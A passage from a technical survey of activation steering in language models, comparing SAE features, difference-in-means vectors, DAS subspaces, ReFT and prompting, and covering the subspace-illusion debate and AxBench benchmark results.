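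In Gemma 2 2B, a layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no effect at moderate strengths, and at a high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

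Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third, and few features scored high on both. Without selection, steered continuations of up to 20 tokens contained 0.5 to 0.6 of the feature's tokens on average. Keeping only features with an output score above 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping the same number at random made no significant difference. A threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60 percent of features and raised the average by about 0.4.

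The measure of success is close to the selection rule, since both use the same 20 tokens. But filtering by output score also improved results on AxBench, which does not score replies by those tokens. The rule may still miss features for broader behaviours. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, yet Templeton and colleagues found features in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet that steer the model. The output score, like Billa's measure of whether the readout detects a concept, best suits concepts that correspond to particular words.

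### The Eiffel Tower replication

An open replication of Golden Gate Claude used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and replaced the bridge with the Eiffel Tower. A search of published labels found a feature in layer 15 of 32 whose most activating passages were all clearly about the tower. The feature was hard to steer with, and worked only within a narrow range of strengths. The best strength was about half the length of a typical activation at that layer.

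The range also depended on the prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as though it were a large metal structure, and at 11 it wrote gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it mentioned the tower at 11 but showed no obvious effect at 8. Even at the best strength, a judge model gave the replies 1.03 out of 2 for including the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The average harmonic mean of the three scores was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for a system prompt with an instruction to mention the tower.

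Setting the feature to a fixed value worked better than adding a constant to it, as it raised the concept score without reducing fluency. Using eight features from four layers, each with a separately optimised strength, hardly helped, as fluency improved slightly but the concept score fell slightly. The features may be redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination because the judge's scores were very noisy.

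This is one concept in one model, and other features may be easier to use. Anthropic tested 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet and found a range of strengths that worked for all of them.

Steering fewer tokens may also make the trade-off less severe. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) combined several features into one direction and added it at randomly chosen tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95 percent of the reduction in toxic text. Steering towards fear or sadness needed about 70 percent of tokens to keep three quarters of the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, text became less fluent as the share of steered tokens grew. The best steering strength tended to rise as that share fell, so part of the gain may come from a smaller total edit.

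### Steering Target Atoms

The Eiffel Tower features came from a search by label. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, choose features from examples instead, and combine many of them. Their method, Steering Target Atoms (STA), starts with questions that each have a safe and an unsafe answer. For every feature $j$, it computes how much higher the feature's average activity is on the safe answers, $\Delta a_j$, and how much more often the feature is active on them. STA keeps the features for which both differences exceed a threshold and adds up their directions:

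$$v = \sum_{j\ \text{kept}} \Delta a_j\, d_j .$$

(Wang and colleagues also add the decoder's bias $b$, which is the same for every behaviour.) If STA kept all features, this sum would be the average reconstruction of the safe answers minus that of the unsafe ones, which is the difference in means without the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. STA uses the dictionary to filter out differences that are weak or unreliable by its criteria.

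The table gives the average success rate in percent on two tests of whether a model avoids harmful or toxic text. Wang and colleagues gave both kinds of vector the same length.

| Model | No edit | Contrastive activation addition | STA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 59.97 | 79.88 | 83.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 83.89 | 95.12 | 97.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.08 | 70.74 | 72.23 |

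STA led in all three models by 1.5 to 3.6 points, though it scored lower on arithmetic problems. On one of the safety tests, it did slightly worse than contrastive activation addition when there were fewer than 32 examples. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested the same selection rule on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, where it beat contrastive activation addition in five of six comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.5 points. Filtering seems to help, but it requires the same labelled pairs as a difference in means, so it loses the advantage of working without labels.

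### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE only approximates the activations. The survey cites work by Gao and colleagues in which replacing activations with the SAE's reconstructions made a model perform about as badly as one trained with 10 percent of the compute. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates the error into linear and nonlinear parts and finds that both contribute to the loss in Gemma 2 9B.

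Adding the error back largely answers this objection when the goal is to strengthen a behaviour. If $\alpha = z_f$, the recipe leaves the activation exactly as it was, so the SAE's inaccuracy does no damage by itself. However, the formulas in Arad and colleagues and in Saha and colleagues omit this step and use only the edited reconstruction, which also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

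The objection is more serious when the goal is to remove a behaviour. If the SAE captures only part of a concept, the rest remains in $e$, and setting the feature to zero doesn't remove it. Marks and colleagues found that deleting the residual-stream errors severely disrupted subject–verb agreement, so the error can contain a lot of useful information. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) proposes training each layer's features to predict the next layer's features instead of reconstructing the activation.

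### Split and absorbed features

The penalty on activity can also favour features that don't match the concepts a researcher cares about. In feature splitting, a broad concept breaks up into narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate features for commas, periods and question marks, but none for punctuation in general.

In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" along a direction $g$ and "lion" along a perpendicular direction $s$, both of length 1. The word "lion" then gives the activation $g + s$. Two separate features can reconstruct it with a total activity of 2. A single feature pointing along $g + s$ can do so with an activity of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the loss is lower if the broad feature stays inactive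 on "lion". *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates this in a toy model and proves that absorption lowers the loss when one concept occurs only together with another.

The effect on steering depends on whether the edit adds or removes the general feature. In the toy model, adding it works as intended because it still writes the correct direction $g$. Setting it to zero fails on "lion", where it was already inactive and the specific feature supplies $g$.

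One remedy is to change how the SAE is trained. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method in which the first features in the dictionary must reconstruct the activation without the others, which keeps general concepts intact in a toy model. Liu and colleagues instead change how features are selected from an existing SAE. They found that some random mixtures of high-ranking features steered better than the 100 with the highest scores, which suggests that the usual rankings miss useful features. Their method therefore adds features whose directions are similar to those of the top-ranked ones. This improved results for all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, but typically by only about one percentage point, and adding related features also brought little in the Eiffel Tower replication.

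### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, which is evidence against the idea that SAEs find the concepts a model uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of features were shared for Pythia 160M (32,768 features per SAE) and 30 percent for Llama 3 8B (about 131,000). When they compared nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear interpretations, so any single SAE probably misses some meaningful features.

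Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

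Training for longer doesn't solve the problem, as 8 percent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE matters more. ReLU SAEs trained with the activity penalty had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs with similar sparsity. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that changing the training procedure made dictionaries more similar across runs in Gemma 2 2B. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled stable features from several runs into a new dictionary, which reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

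Instability is a limited problem for steering alone. If adding a direction has the desired effect, it doesn't matter whether another SAE would have found it. Instability matters more for a safety audit, because the absence of a feature for deception, say, could be an accident of the random seed. A convincing label doesn't guarantee that a feature is reliable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from a GPT-2 with random weights could also get high interpretability scores, although few of those features reappeared in other runs.

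Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every run, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial example where 20 concepts shared a plane. The SAEs found the plane but learned different directions within it. In GPT-2 the shared subspace was far larger. Its effective dimension was about 60 percent of the stream's, so it narrows the search for a steering direction only modestly. Still, where several concepts share a few dimensions, the subspace may be a more reliable unit than any single feature in it.

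## The case for low-rank subspaces

Some concepts may need several directions, even if no other concept uses those directions. An edit along one direction can only add multiples of one vector. That may be enough for a yes-or-no property, but not for choosing among twenty names, each with its own logit to raise. Proponents of low-rank subspaces therefore treat a few directions as one unit. They also distrust directions computed only from differences in activations, since those differences may not affect the output. Instead, they train the subspace and judge it by whether changing it has the effect they expect from a hypothesis about the model.

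### Distributed alignment search

The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It has five steps.

1. Write down a simple algorithm for the task with an intermediate variable, such as whether the first two of four objects are the same.
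2. Choose a place in the model and a number of dimensions $r$, and start from some rotation of the activation.
3. Run the model on a base input $x$ and a source input $x'$. Rotate both activations, replace the first $r$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back and let the model continue.
4. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base input if its intermediate variable had the value from the source input. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make this answer more likely, without changing the model's weights.
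5. After training on many pairs, compute the share of swaps in which the model gives the algorithm's answer. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

If the rows of the matrix $R$ are the $r$ chosen directions, the swap in the third step is

$$h'(x) = h(x) + R^{\top}\big(R\,h(x') - R\,h(x)\big).$$

This is patching confined to a subspace. With as many directions as the activation has coordinates, it becomes ordinary patching.

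Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a tiny network that should output yes only if both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden activation is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each input has its own direction, but neither direction is a coordinate axis. The network outputs yes if the two coordinates of the activation add up to more than 1.8. The inputs $(0, 1)$ give the activation $(-0.34, 0.94)$, and $(1, 1)$ gives $(0.60, 1.28)$. To change only the first input from 0 to 1, we might copy the first coordinate of the second activation into the first activation. This gives $(0.60, 0.94)$, which adds up to 1.54, so the network still outputs no. If we undo the rotation before copying, $(0, 1)$ becomes $(1, 1)$. After we rotate again, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs yes.

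The main experiment used a small network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs true if both pairs match or neither does. In its first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two equality relations with an accuracy of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Geiger and colleagues also looked for the first object's identity in the first relation's subspace and did not find it, so the network seems to store the relation itself.

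The result was less tidy for BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A 64-dimensional subspace passed the test perfectly for the relation between the two words. But a second rotation split this subspace, with an accuracy of 0.97, into parts that held the words' identities. A subspace can therefore behave exactly like a variable in the algorithm and still contain simpler information from which later layers compute the relation.

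### How many dimensions a behaviour needs

In the network for pairs of objects, which had 16 neurons per layer, accuracy was 0.88 with an intervention size of 1, 0.97 with a size of 2, and 1.00 with a size of 8. In BERT, a perfect score for two variables at once took 256 dimensions for each, which together make up two thirds of the activation and so are not low-rank. But 64 dimensions for each gave 0.96, so the other 192 for each added only 0.04.

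With DAS, researchers must choose the size of the subspace in advance and try several values. Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size along with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the source's value the swap copies.

How much extra dimensions help also depends on the number of possible answers. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) trained subspaces of 1 to 64 dimensions on the output of the last layer, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. On the "Mary and John" task with twenty possible names, replacing the whole activation had a larger effect than any single direction in every model, but a smaller effect than learned subspaces with 16 or more dimensions. For tasks with only two possible answers, their theory predicts that extra dimensions hardly raise the largest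 effect a subspace can have, because the output then depends on the activation almost entirely through one direction.

The number of dimensions a concept appears to need depends partly on the test. A concept that looks one-dimensional when the test contrasts two answers may need more dimensions when the test contrasts twenty. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) cites earlier work in which four or more dimensions were often enough when training edits to control a model.

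### From a test to a method of control

DAS takes the new values from a source input. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) learns them instead, so it can steer a model when there is no source input to copy from. *ReFT* (2024) defines its main version, LoReFT, as

$$h' = h + R^{\top}(W h + b - R h).$$

For an activation $h$ with $d$ coordinates, $R$ is an $r \times d$ matrix whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors. These rows span the subspace, and the $r$ numbers in $Rh$ are the activation's current position in it. The $r \times d$ matrix $W$ and the list $b$ of $r$ numbers compute the position that the edit should produce. The transpose $R^{\top}$ turns the difference between the two positions back into a vector with $d$ coordinates. The edit doesn't change the part of the activation outside the subspace.

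Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$ to make the desired responses more likely and leaves the model's own weights alone. The basic edits are all special cases:

- If $W = R$, the edit adds the constant vector $R^{\top} b$, which is ordinary steering.
- If $W = 0$, it sets the position in the subspace to $b$, whatever it was before.
- If $b = 0$ as well, it removes the subspace.

In general, a low-rank subspace edit depends on the activation, so it can push two inputs in opposite directions. This could help with behaviours for which a constant shift is too simple. Braun suspected that this is true of the behaviours that contrastive activation addition fails to steer.

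LoReFT edits only a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so the computation it adds at inference does not grow with the prompt's length. A simpler version, DiReFT, does not require perpendicular directions or subtract $Rh$. It trains faster but performs slightly worse.

### Fewer parameters than LoRA

The usual alternative is LoRA, which changes the weights. It adds a product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $M$:

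$$M' = M + AB .$$

If $M$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $A$ is $d \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times k$, so LoRA trains $r(d + k)$ numbers per weight matrix. LoReFT trains $2rd + r$ numbers per edit, and a steering vector has only $d$.

*ReFT* reports that LoReFT needs 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, with better results on most of its benchmarks. The saving comes from using a lower rank and editing fewer places. Editing activations doesn't by itself save parameters, since the formulas give almost the same number for LoReFT and a LoRA update of one square matrix at equal rank. *OpenDebateEvidence* (2024) fine-tuned models with both methods at their default ranks, 8 for LoRA and 4 for LoReFT. At those ranks, with $d = 4{,}096$, applying LoRA to two square matrices in each of 32 layers takes 4.2 million parameters. Applying LoReFT in four layers, with one edit per layer shared by all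 chosen tokens, takes 131,000, which is 32 times fewer.

Training fewer parameters makes an edit easier to store and train, but it doesn't make the edit's effect on the model smaller. With LoRA, one can also merge the update into the weights, so it adds no overhead when the model runs.

### ReFT-r1

For their benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, reduced ReFT to a single direction $w$ of length 1. In this version, ReFT-r1, the same direction detects a concept and steers towards it. The detection score of token $i$ is

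$$a_i = \max(0,\; h_i \cdot w).$$

During training, the edit adds the direction to every token, multiplied by the average of the $k$ highest scores in the text:

$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\, w .$$

The training loss has two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{j \notin \text{top } k} a_j ,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the edited model gives to a response $y$. The first part makes responses that express the concept more likely. The second pushes the scores of all other tokens towards zero, so that the direction responds to only a few tokens. Each concept takes 144 training examples, half of which express it.

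After training, we steer by adding $\alpha w$ to the stream, just as with a difference in means. ReFT-r1 is therefore another way to get a steering vector, and it steered better than a difference in means on the benchmark. Such training doesn't always help. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered heads selected by activation patching in Qwen-14B, ReFT had a lower average success rate than difference in means on all three tasks. The gap was largest for sycophancy, at 0.41 against 0.78.

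### The subspace illusion

Training optimizes a subspace to produce the right output, whether or not the model normally uses that subspace. Geiger and colleagues found some evidence of this by applying DAS to networks with random weights, which perform at chance. DAS found no subspace that controlled the answer in small networks, but it found some that partly did in networks with far more neurons than inputs, because these had more random structure to search.

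Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the same problem can arise in trained models. Their example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + h_3 = x .$$

The third unit carries the number. The first unit also contains it, but nothing later uses that unit, so it is disconnected. The second unit would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is dormant.

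Now let $x = 1$ and patch in values from a run with $x' = 5$. Patching the first unit gives $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output stays at 1. Patching the second replaces 0 with 0, which changes nothing. But patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between these two units, gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the output we would get if the direction carried the value of $x$. The patch instead takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and uses it to change the output through the dormant one. The third unit, which the network uses to compute its output, stays at 1.

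MLP neurons have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer maps 3,072 neurons to 768 coordinates of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion there using the "Mary and John" task. In this task, some heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to find the other name. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to the task. The researchers trained one DAS direction on that MLP's neurons and one on the residual stream after layer 8, then split each direction into a disconnected part and the rest.

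The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit margin between the right and wrong names. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the intended effect.

| What the patch replaces | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8 | 124 |
| DAS direction | 47 | 141 |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 14 | 128 |
| Disconnected part alone | 0 | 14 |

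In the MLP, the learned direction has a clear effect even though the whole activation has none, and most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed. In the residual stream, the direction works almost as well without its disconnected part. Later layers read every direction of the stream, so "disconnected" there means only that three name movers don't read it. Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentences, which makes overfitting an unlikely explanation. They also found the illusion in 100-dimensional subspaces, and could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

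They argue that the illusion is probably common, because any MLP between two communicating components should contain such a direction. They recommend training subspaces in the residual stream, which all information at that token must pass through, and checking the result with evidence other than its effect on the output.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that a direction that everyone accepts can fail the test of removing its disconnected part. In the three-unit network, the third unit plainly carries the number, but part of its direction, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, has no effect on the output. Patching along the rest, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit would count as an illusion under the test.

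This calculation depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the definition of a patch along a direction requires, the output is 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction then also gives 5. This network has only one output, so the connected part of every direction lies along the same line and the test can't tell any two directions apart. The objection is therefore sound for the example, but it applies less to GPT-2, where the test did separate the MLP from the residual stream.

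Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. The MLP direction switched the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They warn that a large percentage change in the logit margin can mean little. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin halves but the model behaves the same. The warning is fair, but GPT-2's average margin on the task was about 3.5, so losing nearly half of it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with such an effect would together switch the answer.

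The reply is stronger on a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed a model's answers about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that copies one answer into one prompt may not work for any other fact, so it is weak evidence about how the model recalls facts.

The two groups agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the "Mary and John" experiment and found accuracies of 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. The groups still disagree about how to interpret a part of a component that has an effect when the whole component has none. The MLP might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, and Wu and colleagues would consider a well-supported case of this a discovery about the model's structure. Makelov and colleagues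 think exact cancellation is unlikely to be widespread, particularly because the illusion also appears with random weights. They concede that the distinction depends on treating heads and MLPs as separate components. In the three-unit network, rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction the one that carries the number.

### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz make the dispute measurable by comparing each learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. The whole patch involves no training, so it shows how much the model itself passes on there. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and $g$ the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, patching the whole activation moves the output by $g \cdot \Delta$, and patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 moves it by

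$$(g \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

This product is largest when $d$ points halfway between $g$ and $\Delta$, where it equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(g \cdot \Delta + \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert \Delta\rVert\big).$$

The result exceeds $g \cdot \Delta$ unless $g$ and $\Delta$ point the same way. Patching one direction can therefore move the output more than patching the whole activation, because the rest of the activation would pull the output back. In the three-unit network with inputs 1 and 5, $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$ and $g = (0, 2, 1)$, so the whole patch moves the output by 4, while patching only the halfway direction moves it by 8.3. If $g$ and $\Delta$ are perpendicular, the whole patch has no effect but patching the halfway direction still does, as in the illusion.

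Learned directions do exploit this. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on the output of the last layer in 14 models, where patching the whole activation has the same effect as switching the input. With the usual training loss, DAS had a larger effect than the full patch in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, typically 1.6 to 3 times as large. When they instead trained it to match the effect of switching the input, it typically came within 3 percent of that effect. The excess comes mainly from a loss that keeps rewarding larger effects.

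In six models of up to a billion parameters, DAS beat the whole patch at about 90 percent of the places tested. It also changed the output at 4,300 places where the whole patch had no significant positive effect, even when combined with a patch to another part of the sentence. These illusion-like effects were common but usually small, with a median of 4 percent of the effect of switching the input. Many worked by changing how strongly later heads attended to the edited token. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such changes pernicious if they activate hidden pathways, and harmless if they stay in directions that don't affect behaviour.

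A large effect does not prove an illusion either. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also had a larger effect than the whole patch (141 versus 124 percent). Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend reporting the whole patch's effect beside that of the learned direction, without treating any excess over the whole patch as evidence about what the model represents.

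The excess can help with steering, where the aim is to change the output through any pathway that works. Removing a harmful behaviour is riskier, because a trained edit might suppress it through a pathway the model doesn't normally use and leave the usual pathway intact. The behaviour could then return on inputs that the training examples didn't cover. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the concern that edits may work through pathways the model doesn't normally use, but they tested only swaps between inputs, in models without instruction tuning, so it is unclear how often this happens in steering.

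## Which unit controls behaviour best

The best-known comparison of steering methods is AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in January 2025. In its results, a well-written prompt works best, followed by a trained direction, a difference in means, and an SAE feature. The last three are all the same unit, one direction at one layer, so their order is not a ranking of units.

### How AxBench scores a method

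AxBench tests steering methods on two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For every layer, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies expressing each concept, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary replies. Methods that need labelled examples were trained on these replies. Each method was then used to steer the model on ten everyday instructions per concept, at 14 strengths. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept using five of the instructions and tested it on the other five.

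GPT-4o-mini also acts as the judge. It gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}} .$$

A reply with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets $3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5$, a little less than the ordinary average of 1.67. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. In an example from Jørgensen and Hansen, a user asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and a model steered towards China recommended Beijing. The reply got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency, but 0 for the instruction, so it got 0 overall.

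The table gives average scores over the four layers.

| Method | What it changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | A low-rank subspace of the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | The weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction at one layer | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | One direction at one layer | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | One direction at one layer | 0.165 |
| Weights of a linear probe | One direction at one layer | 0.098 |

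Prompting's lead comes mainly from the larger model, where it scores 1.07, compared with about 0.7 on the 2B model. At layer 10 of the 2B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and prompting scored 0.698. The prompts were also fairly elaborate, since a language model wrote one for each concept.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the SAE result. If a feature's label is wrong, the edit adds a direction for something else, and the judge gives it no points for the concept. The supervised methods don't have this problem, because they learn from examples written to fit the label. Using the same examples to select a different SAE feature didn't help, and the score was 0.157. But this selected the feature that best detects the concept, which may not be the one that best produces it. The SAEs for the 2B model were also at a disadvantage because their developers had trained them on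 the base model instead of the instruction-tuned version.

### The rebuttal

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial defence of SAEs. They relabelled the features with data from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball".

1. Run the model on the posts and record, for each feature, the share of a post's tokens on which it is active.
2. Predict that a post has a certain tag if this share exceeds a threshold, and measure how well the predictions match the real tags. The measure is a version of the F1 score that doesn't depend on how common the tag is.
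3. Discard tags that occur fewer than 50 times and features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag.

They then steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32 by setting each feature to a fixed value. They tried values from 100 to 575 on 20 instructions and used cross-validation to choose the best value for each feature. For several forums, the average score was close to LoRA's original score of about 0.6 but below prompting's. On the concept score alone, features nearly matched prompting, so most of the gap comes from fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and doubt that it will replace prompting in products.

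The concepts differ from those in AxBench, which makes the comparison with LoRA hard to interpret. The original lists contain labels like "error messages related to system calls and file operations", whereas the new concepts are topics that people commonly write about. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so they are probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original study and did not train LoRA on the new concepts, where it might have scored higher too. Their result applies only to features that match some tag unusually well, and someone who starts with a particular concept may find no such feature.

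Other differences probably matter less. Jørgensen and Hansen used sparser SAEs, but found that sparsity made little difference. They also set features to fixed values instead of adding a constant, which Wu and colleagues had found to be worse on average (0.088 against 0.165). They say that the original study used one strength for all concepts, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept, so the two studies do not differ in this respect.

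When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under their published labels, the scores were close to the original ones. This suggests that the improvement comes from selecting features and labels. The selected features did better than random ones even under their old labels, so the new labels can't explain all of the improvement.

### Scores that leave out the failures

Arad and colleagues had already improved the SAE scores by keeping only features with a high output score. With a threshold of 0.1, the average rose to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 0.470 at layer 31. ReFT-r1 had scored 0.630 and 0.401 at these layers. But when Arad and colleagues repeated the original SAE test without the filter, they got 0.293 and 0.387, up from 0.191 and 0.140. At layer 31, three quarters of the improvement over the original score therefore appeared without any filtering. Arad and colleagues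 suggest that the difference between the two unfiltered tests may come from new instructions or an unstable judge. Small differences between AxBench scores from different papers are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

A filter can also raise the average without improving how well any concept is steered. Suppose half of all concepts score 0.6 and the other half score 0. The average is 0.3, but a filter that discards the second half raises it to 0.6. The ReFT-r1 score, by contrast, includes every concept.

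*From Input to Output* (2026) deals with this by plotting the score against the share of concepts that a filter keeps. The study used 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, where the average score without a filter was 0.140. Filtering by descriptions of what activates each feature and what it produces gave an area under this curve 23 percent larger than with no filter and 30.5 percent larger than with the output-score filter. This implies that filtering by output score was about 6 percent worse than not filtering. The benefit that Arad and colleagues found in the 9B model may therefore not extend to the smaller one.

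### A comparison at equal edit size

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues compared SAE features, probes and steering vectors with edits based on the logit lens. To steer towards "yoga" with the logit lens, they raised that word's readout score at a middle layer to a multiple of the highest score, then turned the scores back into an activation with an approximate inverse of the readout. The tuned lens works the same way but adds a learned linear correction.

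The study covered GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. It used 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco. An edit succeeded if the topic's name appeared in the next 30 tokens. Because a strength of 2 means something different for each method, Bhalla and colleagues compared edits of equal relative size,

$$\frac{\lVert h' - h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert} .$$

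The two lenses generally had the highest success rates, although ReFT-r1 did better in Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which it was tested. The lenses succeeded about 50 to 60 percent of the time while keeping the text roughly as coherent as it was without an edit. Prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence than any edit.

This test favours the lenses because it checks for a particular word, and the lenses directly raise that word's score. They are less useful for behaviours with no obvious word, and Bhalla and colleagues could not use the logit lens to make a model answer in French. No editing method worked consistently across models for French, religious references or gendered language. The test also puts SAEs at a disadvantage. The researchers did not add the reconstruction error back, so an SAE edit altered the activations considerably even before it changed any feature.

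SAE edits moved the activation in a direction nearly perpendicular to that of lens edits for the same topic, even when both succeeded. So more than one direction at a given layer can make a model write about a topic such as coffee, and the choice of unit doesn't determine which one a method finds.

### One unit, many scores

Later work on AxBench shows how much steering scores depend on finding a good direction. Every method in the next table adds one direction to the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The newer scores come from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, except the score for the vector trained to imitate a prompt. That one comes from *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), which fitted the vector to the model's activations when a prompt asks for the concept.

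| How the direction is found and applied | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained at a fixed strength of 1 | 0.024 |
| SAE feature with its published label | 0.191 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 |
| Trained at varying strengths, with the best one chosen afterwards | 0.788 |
| Trained together with its strength | 0.821 |
| Trained together with its strength, added to four prompt tokens only | 0.859 |
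| Trained to imitate a prompt | 0.903 |
| Trained on preferred and rejected replies, added to four prompt tokens only | 0.905 |

Every row uses the same unit, yet the scores range from almost zero to 0.905. The gap between SAE features and ReFT-r1 is about half of this range, so it isn't evidence that one unit is better than another. The original AxBench study also couldn't show that a direction is better than a head or a neuron, because it did not test heads or neurons.

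The best training method also depends on the model. In the 9B model, training to imitate a prompt gave a score of 0.903, compared with 0.633 for training on the text of the replies. At layer 20 of the 2B model, imitating a prompt gave the lower score, 0.311 compared with 0.504.

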